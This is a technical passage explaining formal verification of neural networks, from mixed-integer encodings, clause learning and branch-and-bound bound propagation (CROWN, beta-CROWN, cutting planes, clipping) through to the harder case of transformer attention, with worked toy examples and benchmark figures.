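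Tjeng and colleagues traced much of Gurobi's poor performance to loose encodings, not to mixed-integer programming itself. Their program was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a digit classifier err. The comparison is rough because they took Reluplex's times from another group's experiments, but the gap is large. For the classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, they took about ten hours on eight processors to determine whether each test image had a misclassified version within the allowed change. Exactly 4.38% did, and the program certified that the rest did not. Their largest network, a classifier of small color photographs, had 107,496 units, and the solver reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images.

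These sizes can't be compared directly with the 300 ReLUs of the aircraft networks, because the image questions covered tiny boxes, in which most neurons are stable, while the aircraft questions covered wide ranges of distance, angle and speed. Training also affected solving time. A second digit classifier with the same 4,804 ReLUs but different training had an average of 546 unstable neurons instead of 121, and took 136 seconds per image instead of 3.5. A third, with only 500 ReLUs, took 312 seconds because about 298 of them were unstable and the solver could not rule out any of the ten digit labels in advance. Searching a wide set of responses to a reward model is likely to resemble the aircraft case more than the image case.

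### Learning from refuted combinations

When a solver splits on one neuron after another, it can reach a contradiction that depends on only a few of those splits. If the contradiction followed from the fifth of eight nested splits, for example, Reluplex undid the last three at once. Modern logic solvers also record the cause, a technique called conflict-driven clause learning. If "neuron 12 on and neuron 40 off" is impossible, the solver stores that fact as a learned clause and never tries the pair again, whatever the states of the other neurons.

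*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a tool that guesses whether neurons are on or off and learns a clause from each guess that fails. Its example network has two hidden neurons, p = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1) and q = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output q − p − 1. The goal is to prove that the output is never positive when −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2. A first estimate shows only that the output is at most 1, so a counterexample is still possible. NeuralSAT then guesses that q is off. This limits the output to at most −1, which rules out a counterexample with q off, so the tool learns the clause "q is on". With q on, x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1, which makes p at least 0.5, so p must be on too. With both neurons on, the output is 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which never exceeds −0.5, so NeuralSAT returns UNSAT (no counterexample exists)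 after a single guess.

In a network with n neurons, a clause that mentions c of them excludes up to 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ combinations. The largest network in Duong and colleagues' tests had 62,464 neurons, and its clauses mentioned 16 on average. A clause of that length could exclude up to 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ combinations. This exaggerates the saving, because a solver would never have visited most of them individually. Running times are a better guide. NeuralSAT sometimes restarts its search with a different order of guesses, keeping the clauses it has learned. On 60 deliberately hard image problems, it solved 58 with restarts and 38 without. Both versions learned clauses, so the difference measures the benefit of restarts that keep them, not of clause learning alone.

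Marabou, Reluplex's direct successor, took longer to adopt the technique. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes full clause learning as work in progress. By then Marabou had replaced the Reluplex procedure with DeepSoI, which adds up how badly the trial values violate the ReLUs and tries to reduce the total to zero. If it gets stuck, Marabou splits on the neuron with the most effect on that total. Marabou can also pass the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer program, because the two approaches tend to succeed on different problems.

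*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) then combined Marabou with a modern logic solver. When Marabou refutes a case, the tool inspects the proof and builds the learned clause from only the choices the proof used. On problems with no counterexample, this made it 2.3 to 5 times faster on average than the version of Marabou it was tested against. On problems with a counterexample, results ranged from somewhat slower to almost three times faster. In the same tests, NeuralSAT solved all 180 questions about the aircraft networks, averaging about two minutes when a counterexample existed and 76 seconds when none did. Both routes are still in use. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues report, NeuralSAT came second to α,β-CROWN, which uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks.

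Solvers can also reuse learned clauses from one question to the next. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) proves that a clause remains valid if the new question concerns the same network and allows no inputs or outputs that the old one excluded. Reusing clauses made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster. The experiments mainly narrowed the inputs, but the proof also covers narrowing the outputs, as happens in a search for a reward model's maximum. Clauses learned while checking whether any response scores above 5 remain valid when checking for scores above 8. The reverse does not hold, because a combination of neuron states that cannot produce a score above 8 may still produce a 6.

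## How do relaxations and branch-and-bound speed up the search?

A large network's ReLUs have too many on-off combinations for a solver to examine each one, but a relaxation lets it discard many at once with a fast calculation. The relaxation replaces the exact constraints with looser ones that every real run of the network still satisfies, so the highest score under the looser constraints is at least the true maximum. If that score is below the threshold, no counterexample exists. If it is above, the solver uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases, where the relaxation is usually tighter, and bounds each one.

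### Three bounds on the toy reward head

The toy head from the previous section computes f = 2z₁ + z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(h₁), z₂ = ReLU(h₂), h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the true maximum is 2, at (1, 0). Suppose we want to prove that f never exceeds 2.2.

Interval arithmetic is the crudest relaxation. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between −1 and 1, so z₁ and z₂ are each at most 1 and f is at most 3. This bound is too high to prove the property. No input scores 3, because that would require the input to be (1, 0) for one neuron and (1, 1) for the other.

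The triangle relaxation keeps some of the connection between h and z. Plotted for h between l and u, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ h
- z ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l)

A mixed-integer solver gets the same region when it lets a neuron's binary variable take fractional values. For the toy head, l = −1 and u = 1, so the last inequality becomes z ≤ (h + 1)/2. Applying it to both neurons gives

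f ≤ (h₁ + 1) + (h₂ + 1)/2 = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1.

The right-hand side is largest at (1, 0), where it equals 2.5. At that point h₂ is 0, so the true z₂ is 0, but the triangle allows 0.5, and this gap accounts for the whole error.

Since neuron 2 causes the error, the solver splits on it:

- If neuron 2 is off, z₂ = 0 and f ≤ h₁ + 1 = x₁ − x₂ + 1, which is at most 2.
- If neuron 2 is on, z₂ = h₂ and f ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1) + (x₁ + x₂ − 1) = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

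Both bounds are below 2.2, so the property holds. The proof needs two cases instead of the four in the full enumeration, because neuron 1 never had to be split.

### Bounds by substitution

For a network with many layers, a solver can put all the triangles into one linear program. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *Beta-CROWN* that this gives fairly tight bounds but takes a lot of computation, and that linear-programming solvers are hard to run in parallel on GPUs. Linear bound propagation doesn't need a linear-programming solver. Its standard version, CROWN, dates from 2018.

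CROWN starts from the score, which is a weighted sum of the last ReLU layer's outputs, and replaces each output z with a linear expression in that neuron's input h. For an upper bound on the score, the replacements are:

| Neuron | Replacement for z |
| --- | --- |
| Always on | h |
| Always off | 0 |
| Unstable, with a positive weight in the sum | u(h − l)/(u − l) |
| Unstable, with a negative weight in the sum | αh, for any α from 0 to 1 |

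The last row uses a line below the ReLU because, with a negative weight, a smaller output means a higher score. The score now has an upper bound that is linear in the layer's inputs. Each of those inputs is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so CROWN substitutes that sum, collects the weights and repeats the step layer by layer until the bound is a single linear expression in the network's input. Its maximum over a box can be computed in one pass over the coordinates, as for a linear reward head. A lower bound, used for a safety classifier, works the same way with the two lines swapped.

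The toy head has only one ReLU layer, so CROWN's calculation is the same one that gave 2.5. It gives a tighter bound than interval arithmetic because it adds up each input's coefficients across neurons before applying the limits of the box. Neuron 1 contributes −x₂ to the bound and neuron 2 contributes +0.5x₂, which partly cancel. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately, so these terms can't cancel.

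The replacements require l and u for every unstable neuron. CROWN computes them by working forward through the layers, bounding each neuron's input the same way it bounds the score.

### Adjusting slopes and using the splits

Every slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. For example, let g(x) = 0.5x − max(0, x) for x from −1 to 1, whose true maximum is 0. Replacing max(0, x) with αx gives the upper bound (0.5 − α)x. With α at 0 or 1, this bound reaches 0.5. With α = 0.5, it is 0 everywhere, which matches the true maximum. A version called α-CROWN adjusts all the slopes by gradient steps to tighten the final bound. It can stop at any step and still have a valid bound.

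When a solver splits on neuron 1 and takes the "off" case, it can set z₁ to 0 and exclude inputs for which h₁ > 0. Plain bound propagation sets z₁ to 0 but does not exclude those inputs, because it bounds each neuron independently (*Closing the Loop*, 2026). The proof above did not need to exclude them, but other proofs do.

For example, suppose that neuron 1 is off, so x₁ ≤ x₂, and that the substitutions end with the expression 2x₁ − x₂. Its maximum over the whole square is 2, but it reaches this only at (1, 0), which violates x₁ ≤ x₂. β-CROWN adds a term β(x₂ − x₁), with β ≥ 0. Since x₂ − x₁ is never negative in this case, the sum is never below the original expression, so the sum's maximum over the square is still a valid upper bound. With β = 1, the sum is x₁, and its maximum is 1, which is also the true maximum of the original expression in this case.

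Wang and colleagues give each split neuron its own multiplier β, add the term as the substitution passes that neuron's layer, and tune all the α and β values together. They prove that the best values give the same bound as the linear program with triangles and split constraints if the limits l and u stay fixed. Tuning those limits too can give a tighter bound than the linear program. The multipliers also help when no input satisfies all of a case's decisions, because raising them can then push the upper bound down without limit, and the solver discards the case.

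### The branch-and-bound loop

The following loop decides whether f(x) ≤ c for every x in a set S:

```
open = [S, with no neuron decided]
while open is not empty:
    remove a batch of cases from open
    for every case in the batch, in parallel:
        U = upper bound on f, after tuning α and β
        x = input in S where the bounding line peaks
        if f(x) > c:
            return SAT and x
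        if U > c:
            choose an unstable neuron not yet decided
            add to open: this case with the neuron off
            add to open: this case with the neuron on
return UNSAT
```

With c = 2.2, the loop bounds the toy head by 2.5 on its first pass and tries the input (1, 0), which scores only 2. It then splits on neuron 2, bounds both halves by 2, discards them and returns UNSAT. With c = 1.5, it would return SAT on the first pass, because (1, 0) is a counterexample.

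Once branching has decided every unstable neuron in a case, no relaxation error remains. The solver can then find the case's exact maximum by tuning β until it converges or by solving a linear program. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that β-CROWN with branch-and-bound is sound and complete. Plain CROWN with branch-and-bound is not complete because it cannot detect contradictory splits or solve the final linear cases exactly.

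If a run stops early, the highest U among the open cases is still an upper bound on f over all of S. For example, a solver that runs out of time before proving that no listed response scores above 10 may still have proved that none scores above 14.

The loop suits GPUs because all the cases share the same network weights. They differ only in which neurons are fixed and in their α and β values, so one set of large matrix multiplications can bound thousands of cases together. In tests on a small classifier of color photographs, an older tool that used linear programs averaged about 1,000 cases and 2,368 seconds per question, and 36% of the questions timed out after an hour. With the same rule for choosing neurons, Wang and colleagues' method averaged about 510,000 cases and 226 seconds, roughly 5,000 times as many cases per second, and 6% timed out. The method is faster partly because it computes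 the limits of most neurons only once, at the start. This makes each bound looser, but for most of their networks the extra cases more than made up for it.

A solver can split the input box instead of a neuron by cutting the range of one coordinate in two. This works well for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs. It is much less promising for text, since cutting each coordinate of a single 4,000-dimensional embedding once would produce 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

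The tool α,β-CROWN combines all these parts and handles many functions besides ReLU. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won that year's competition.

### Which neuron to split

The choice of neuron affects how many cases the solver must examine. If the toy proof had split on neuron 1 first, the "off" half would have needed no further split, because its bound is (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1. In the "on" half, the bound is 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 2.5x₁ − 1.5x₂, which still reaches 2.5. That half would need another split, on neuron 2, so the proof would take three cases instead of two. In a large search, an unhelpful split near the start can double the work that follows. Tightening the bounds after each split slows this growth, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026)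 notes, but the number of cases can still rise exponentially with depth.

A common rule, BaBSR, uses a quick formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound, and picks the neuron with the highest estimate. Filtered smart branching takes the few neurons with the highest estimates, computes bounds for both halves of each split, and picks the neuron whose split improves the bound most. On the photograph classifier above, this reduced the average number of cases from about 510,000 to 208,000, and the time from 226 seconds to 118.

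In *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) go further by simulating two levels of splits before committing to one. This is slow, so they do it only near the start of the search, where a good choice saves the most work. One of their scoring rules counts the neurons that become stable in each half. If a split stabilizes *a* neurons in one half and *b* in the other, its score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). Stabilizing five in each half scores about 2.3, while stabilizing nine in one and one in the other scores about 0.8. Balanced splits score higher because a half that barely changes is nearly as hard to solve as the original problem. With lookahead, the tools they tested solved up to 57% more problems.

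### The convex relaxation barrier

Better slopes cannot bring the toy head's first bound below 2.5. The triangle is the smallest convex region around a ReLU's graph, so any convex relaxation that treats each neuron's output as a function of its own input h must include the whole triangle. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that a large family of methods, including CROWN and several that start from a dual form of the problem, cannot give a tighter bound than the best relaxation of each layer taken separately. For ReLU networks, that relaxation is the linear program with a triangle at every neuron.

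They then measured how much room was left below that limit by solving the linear programs exactly for classifiers of digits and small photographs, which took more than 22 CPU-years. The programs proved images safe against changes only slightly larger than a faster method had already certified. The smallest changes that produced a successful attack were 1.5 to 5 times larger than those the programs certified. Some of this gap may come from attacks that missed a smaller change, but a gap also remained where a mixed-integer solver found the exact answer. Solving the same relaxation faster would therefore not have helped much.

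The barrier applies to a single bound without splits. Branch-and-bound overcomes it by splitting the problem into smaller cases, though it then has more cases to bound. Other methods overcome it by relaxing something larger than one neuron's input and output.

### Relaxations that get past the barrier

It is possible to pass the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, relate a neuron's output to all the separate values that feed into it, not just to their weighted sum h. In the toy head, x₁ is at most 1, so z₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. For the same reason, z₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is at most x₂. Together these give

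f = 2z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2(1 − x₂) + x₂ = 2 − x₂,

which is at most 2. The bound is exact without any split. The triangle misses it because it uses only h₂, and h₂ = 0 at (0.5, 0.5) as well as at (1, 0).

A neuron with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues add them only as needed, using a procedure that finds the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. Their fast version, which works by substitution like CROWN, certified more images than the full linear program with triangle relaxations.

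Another approach relaxes several neurons together. In the toy head, neurons 1 and 2 satisfy z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 everywhere on the square. Since z₁ is also at most 1, f = z₁ + (z₁ + z₂) ≤ 2, which is again exact. Tools such as kPoly and PRIMA compute such joint inequalities for small groups of neurons.

*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) compares these relaxations on piecewise-linear functions of one input. Every convex function of this type can be computed by some ReLU network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly. Multi-neuron relaxations extend this result to non-convex functions, using a single layer. However, *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves that even multi-neuron relaxations cannot bound ReLU networks exactly in general. The bounds can be made exact by dividing the input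 set into suitable convex pieces or by adding carefully designed ReLUs to the network.

Semidefinite relaxations start by describing the ReLU exactly with the constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ h and z(z − h) = 0. The last constraint forces z to be either 0 or h. The relaxation treats every product of two variables as a new unknown and collects these unknowns in a matrix. If the entries were actual products, then for any weights on the variables, multiplying each entry by the weights of its two variables and adding the results would give the square of a weighted sum, which cannot be negative. The relaxation keeps this condition, which means the matrix must be positive semidefinite, but no longer requires the entries to be actual products. Because the matrix has entries for products of different neurons' values, it captures relations between neurons that a separate triangle for each neuron misses. The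 drawback is that the matrix grows with the square of the number of variables.

Wang and colleagues compared these methods with branch-and-bound on 200 images and a digit classifier trained to resist attacks:

| Method | Images certified | Average time per image |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CROWN, without splits | 1.0% | 0.1 seconds |
| Semidefinite relaxation (SDP-FO) | 43.4% | over 20 hours |
| Multi-neuron relaxation (PRIMA) | 44.5% | 136 seconds |
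| β-CROWN with branch-and-bound | 70.5% | 21 seconds |

No method could have certified more than 76.5% of the images, because the network misclassified the rest or an attack succeeded on them. The semidefinite figures come from that method's original paper, so the times are only roughly comparable, but by these figures branch-and-bound was more than 3,000 times faster. In this test, computing many loose bounds quickly worked better than computing a few tight ones slowly.

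### Cutting planes

The inequality z₁ + z₂ ≤ 1 can also serve as a cutting plane, an extra constraint that removes points the relaxation allows but the network cannot produce. At (1, 0), the triangles allow z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5, which this cut removes. Mixed-integer solvers have long generated cuts automatically. GCP-CROWN adds them to bound propagation by giving each cut a multiplier, much as β-CROWN does for each split, so a GPU can still compute the bounds.

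BICCOS derives its cuts from cases that the search has already ruled out. Suppose the solver has shown that no counterexample has neuron 12 on and neuron 40 off. If the binary variables a₁₂ and a₄₀ equal 1 when their neurons are on, the inequality a₁₂ ≤ a₄₀ excludes that combination. This inequality serves the same purpose as a learned clause in NeuralSAT, but it also tightens the relaxation when the solver has not yet decided either neuron.

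*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports results for both methods on the same digit classifier. β-CROWN alone certified 71.0% of images, GCP-CROWN with cuts from a mixed-integer solver certified 71.5%, and BICCOS certified 76.0%, just short of the 76.5% limit. On a larger photograph classifier, the figures were 47.0%, 49.5% and 51.0%, with a limit of 65.0%, so the cuts closed less than a quarter of the gap between β-CROWN alone and the limit.

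### Clipping away the inputs already proved safe

Both kinds of cut improve the final bound but leave the limits l and u of earlier neurons mostly unchanged. Recomputing those limits for every case is slow. A full recalculation takes about 10 seconds per case for one network that Zhou and colleagues describe. Clip-and-Verify tightens the limits in about 0.3 seconds by reusing linear expressions that the solver has already computed.

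For the toy head, the first pass gave f ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 1, so every input where the right-hand side is at most 2.2 is already known to be safe. Any counterexample must therefore satisfy 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ > 1.2. Since x₂ is at least 0, this requires x₁ > 0.8, and since x₁ is at most 1, it requires x₂ < 0.6. The solver can shrink the search from the unit square to the box with x₁ from 0.8 to 1 and x₂ from 0 to 0.6.

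In this smaller box, h₁ is at least 0.2, so neuron 1 is always on. The limits of h₂ shrink to −0.2 and 0.6, which gives z₂ ≤ 0.75(h₂ + 0.2). The new bound is

f ≤ 2(x₁ − x₂) + 0.75(x₁ + x₂ − 0.8) = 2.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ − 0.6,

which is at most 2.15. The property f ≤ 2.2 now follows without any split.

Relaxed clipping replaces the remaining region with the smallest box around it. Complete clipping keeps the region's linear constraints and uses them to tighten each neuron's bounds directly. With one constraint, it only has to choose a single multiplier, which a sort can do exactly. With several, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. In one comparison, this took 0.0028 seconds per round, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for bounds of similar accuracy. When the solver splits on neurons instead of inputs, the split decisions supply the linear constraints.

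Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of clipping on three sets of competition problems, counting the cases that α,β-CROWN examined and the total time on the problems it verified:

| Problems | Without clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neural controllers | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| Aircraft networks | 7.2 million cases, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
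| Networks used in computer systems | 4.4 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96%, 79% and 52% of the cases, but removing more cases did not always shorten the search. On the computer-systems problems, it left slightly fewer cases than relaxed clipping but took more than twice as long, because each case required more computation.

Complete clipping was most useful on harder problems, such as proving that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a wide range of starting states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished this proof after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in about 58 hours after examining 2.6 billion cases, and complete clipping finished in about 22 hours after examining 1.1 billion. For a version with a larger range, only complete clipping finished within three days.

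## What changes when the network is a transformer reading text?

The encodings described so far work because a ReLU has only two linear pieces. A transformer's attention layers multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the text, then apply exponentials and divisions. No finite number of linear pieces describes these steps exactly, so researchers have either changed the network or accepted bounds in place of exact answers.

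### Three steps that ReLU encodings cannot express

An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies every token's current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update a position with query q, the head gives each position j the score

sⱼ = (q·kⱼ)/√d,

where kⱼ is the key at position j, d is the number of coordinates in a key, and q·kⱼ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

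aⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

The head's output is the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ, where vⱼ is the value at position j.

The first obstacle is the product of query and key. Suppose each has one coordinate and both depend on the same input t between 0 and 1, with q = t and k = 1 − t. Their product, t(1 − t), is at most 0.25. A linear relaxation has to replace this product with a sum of separate terms in q and k. Since k is at most 1 and q is not negative, qk ≤ q, and similarly qk ≤ k. Either bound alone reaches 1, four times the true maximum. The same problem arises when the head multiplies attention weights by values.

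The softmax adds a second source of error because its weights depend on one another. If two tokens each have a score between −1 and 1, each weight lies between 0.12 and 0.88. If both values are 5, the output is always 5, because the weights sum to 1. A relaxation that bounds the weights separately allows both to be 0.88 at once, which gives an output of 8.8.

Layer normalization, which most transformers apply before or after each part of a layer, is the third obstacle. It replaces each coordinate xᵢ of a vector with

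gᵢ(xᵢ − m)/√(v + δ) + bᵢ,

where m and v are the mean and variance of the vector's coordinates, gᵢ and bᵢ are learned, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The variance is a sum of squares, which is easy to overestimate one term at a time. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, works out the size of the error. If a vector has D coordinates and length at most ρ, its variance is at most ρ²/D. Bounding each squared deviation separately lets all of them peak together, which gives (D − 1)ρ²/D. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 768-coordinate vectors, that is 767 times too high. Several of the verification papers below avoid the problem by training models whose normalization subtracts the mean but doesn't divide.

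### An exact encoding with sparsemax

Liao and colleagues made exact verification possible by replacing the softmax with sparsemax. This function also produces weights that add up to 1, but it is piecewise linear and can set weights to exactly 0. It subtracts a threshold τ from each score and replaces negative results with 0. Finding τ takes three steps:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest, and call them û₁, û₂ and so on.
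2. For each rank k, compute ρₖ = 1 + k·ûₖ − (û₁ + … + ûₖ). The number of positive results, r, is the number of tokens that get a nonzero weight.
3. Set τ = (û₁ + … + ûᵣ − 1)/r.

For scores of 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the values of ρₖ are 1, 0.6 and −1.6, so two tokens get a nonzero weight. The threshold is (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3, and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

A solver doesn't know the order of the scores in advance, because it changes with the input. The encoding therefore includes a square table P of binary variables, in which a 1 in row i and column j means that score j has rank i. Every row and every column must sum to 1. Two more constraints, û = Pu (where u lists the unsorted scores) and û₁ ≥ û₂ ≥ …, force P to describe the correct order. For the second step, a binary variable ζₖ records whether ρₖ is positive:

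- ρₖ ≤ M⁺·ζₖ
- −ρₖ + η ≤ M⁻·(1 − ζₖ)

η is a tiny positive number, such as 10⁻⁶. If ζₖ = 0, the first inequality requires ρₖ ≤ 0. If ζₖ = 1, the second requires ρₖ ≥ η. This is the big-M method again, and tight constants matter as they do for ReLUs. Liao and colleagues prove that M⁺ can be 1, because ρ₁ is always 1 and later values are never larger. They compute M⁻ from the limits on the scores.

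The products of queries with keys and of weights with values remain, and the third step adds another product of variables, τ times r. The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), which is generally harder to solve than the mixed-integer linear programs used for ReLU networks.

The test case was a lane-departure warning system. The network had one layer, two attention heads and about 1,600 neurons, and its layer normalization omitted the usual division by the standard deviation. It read 14 driving measurements at each of ten time steps and predicted whether the car was about to leave its lane. The search could change only the measurements at the last time step, but the optimization problem still had about 2,500 binary variables and 700 quadratic constraints. Gurobi averaged 2,367 seconds on five inputs and reached its one-hour limit on at least one of them.

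Two additions reduced the average to 223 seconds. One computes limits for each sparsemax weight, using the fact that a weight is lowest when its own score is lowest and all the others are highest. The other searches close to the original input first and moves outward, because counterexamples often lie nearby. The average is still much longer than the 3.5 seconds per image that Tjeng and colleagues needed to verify a digit classifier with three times as many units. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that attention adds a lot to the verification time.

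Liao and colleagues then asked whether transformers are more robust than plain ReLU networks of similar size. Their transformer was slightly more accurate (98.3% versus 97.5%). On 60 inputs, it tolerated larger changes than the plain network in 26 cases and smaller ones in 32, which is close to even. A second comparison showed a clearer difference. They trained five networks of each kind and checked each on 20 inputs against changes of total size 0.01. The plain networks passed all 100 checks, while the transformers passed 69. This shows that a more accurate design can be more fragile, but a single small task is weak evidence about transformers in general.

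The encoding applies only to models trained with sparsemax. Sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on the lane task, but widely used language models and the reward models built on them use softmax.

### Bounds for softmax attention

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verification method for transformers, which is sound but incomplete. The method extends linear bound propagation by replacing each product with a linear bound like qk ≤ q above. It breaks the softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and another product, and bounds each in turn.

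They tested it on small transformers that classified reviews as positive or negative. One word's vector could move by up to some distance, and the method looked for the largest distance at which it could prove that the label stays the same. These are the averages for Yelp reviews, using ordinary straight-line distance:

| Layers | Proved with interval arithmetic | Proved with linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
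| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Each extra layer made the interval bounds several hundred times worse or more. Linear bounds did far better, but the proved distance still fell from 48% of the distance to the nearest label-changing word to 7%. Loose bounds may not explain all of that gap, since a vector that matches no word could change the label at a shorter distance. Shi and colleagues filled the last column by trying every word in the vocabulary, which already gives the exact answer for single-word swaps.

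Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with a method based on zonotopes, which are shapes formed by adding line segments together. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the zonotope method was notably faster than the earlier method but did not verify more.

Later work improved the bounds on products. The toy product qk satisfies both qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k, so it is also at most any weighted average of q and k. With equal weights, the bound is (t + 1 − t)/2 = 0.5, half of what either bound gives alone. Huang and colleagues tune the weights for each product by gradient steps, as α-CROWN tunes the slopes of ReLU bounds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same family of bounds by writing the smaller of two bounds A and B as A − ReLU(A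 − B), then applying the usual linear relaxation to that ReLU.

The gains in the two papers look very different. On three-layer Yelp models, Huang and colleagues raised the average proved distance from 0.130 to 0.142, about 9%. A query took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the older method. Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers. They report almost no improvement at one layer and an improvement of 3.6 times at six, though that figure is the best case rather than the average. Both papers find that tuning helps more in deeper models, which makes sense because a loose bound in an early layer widens every range computed after it.

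The softmax can also be bounded more tightly. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives curved bounds on it, and linear versions of these verified more cases than the older linear bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of the problem exactly: finding the largest possible weighted average when the values are fixed and each score lies in a known interval. At that maximum, the highest-value tokens have scores at the upper ends of their intervals and the rest have scores at the lower ends, so only the cutoff between the two groups has to be found.

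For example, let three tokens have values 5, 1 and 0, and let each e^(sⱼ) lie between 1 and 2. If every e^(sⱼ) is 1, the weighted average is (5 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2. Raising only the first to 2 gives (10 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.75, raising the first two gives (10 + 2 + 0)/5 = 2.4, and raising all three gives 2 again, so the maximum is 2.75. With K tokens, the method checks K + 1 candidates instead of 2ᴷ.

This made a large difference on small image classifiers with a single attention layer. For a model that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the share of images certified rose from 20.3% with CROWN to 77.8% when each pixel could change by 0.03. In a harder test, with clothing images and a full transformer layer that included the feed-forward part, the share rose from 5.6% to 14.0% with changes of 0.02, although the model classified 70.8% of unaltered images correctly.

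Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method can get a tighter bound from the score intervals and fixed values alone. A tighter bound has to use information about how scores and values vary together. Suppose one token has score t and value −t, with t between −1 and 1, and the only other token has score 0 and value 0. The output is largest at t = −1, where the first token has value 1 and weight 0.27, so the output is at most 0.27. A bound that treats score and value separately combines the value 1 with the highest weight, 0.73, which occurs only at t = 1, and so gives a limit of 0.73.

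### Splitting curves instead of ReLUs

Branch-and-bound can also tighten these relaxations, for example by splitting the range of t in the toy product at 0.5. On the lower half, q is at most 0.5 and k is at least 0.5, so (0.5 − q)(k − 0.5) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives qk ≤ 0.5(q + k) − 0.25. Since q + k = 1, the bound is 0.25. The upper half gives the same result, so one split makes the bound exact.

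Halving the range of a curved function, such as an exponential or a product, usually leaves some error in each half, whereas a split on a ReLU leaves none. Splitting the inputs finely enough can still settle whether the true maximum exceeds the threshold if there is some distance between the two, but the number of cases can be enormous.

In 2025, Shi and a different group of coauthors published GenBaB, which extends branch-and-bound from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions. Rezazadeh and Davoodi group it with the exact methods that can give complete answers on small problems but don't scale to ordinary softmax attention. In their tests on small attention models, they gave α,β-CROWN's branch-and-bound 600 seconds per question. On one model with four tokens, it certified 50.0% of cases, while their bound certified 62.5% without any splitting. Across these tests, branch-and-bound took 268 to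 395 seconds on average, and their method took less than 0.1 seconds. With a longer time limit, branch-and-bound might have certified more cases than their method, because it can keep improving its bounds and theirs can't.

### When one attention head is easy and when it is hard

The papers above improve the bounds but don't explain how difficult the underlying problem is. Ataei determines this for a single attention head, where the score to maximize is a weighted sum of the coordinates of the head's output. The difficulty comes from the product of query and key, not from the softmax.

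If the query and one key can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard, even with only two tokens. No known algorithm solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The proof starts from the maximum-cut problem, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The score can reach its maximum with every coordinate of the query and key at −1 or 1, and these values then describe the best division. The head's output rises with the score, so an algorithm that finds the highest output can also solve maximum cut. The problem grows with the number of coordinates, while the number of tokens stays at two.

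Approximating the worst case is also hard. Ataei considers two-token heads whose score can range over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can bound the worst case of every such head to within 1/200 of the output's full range.

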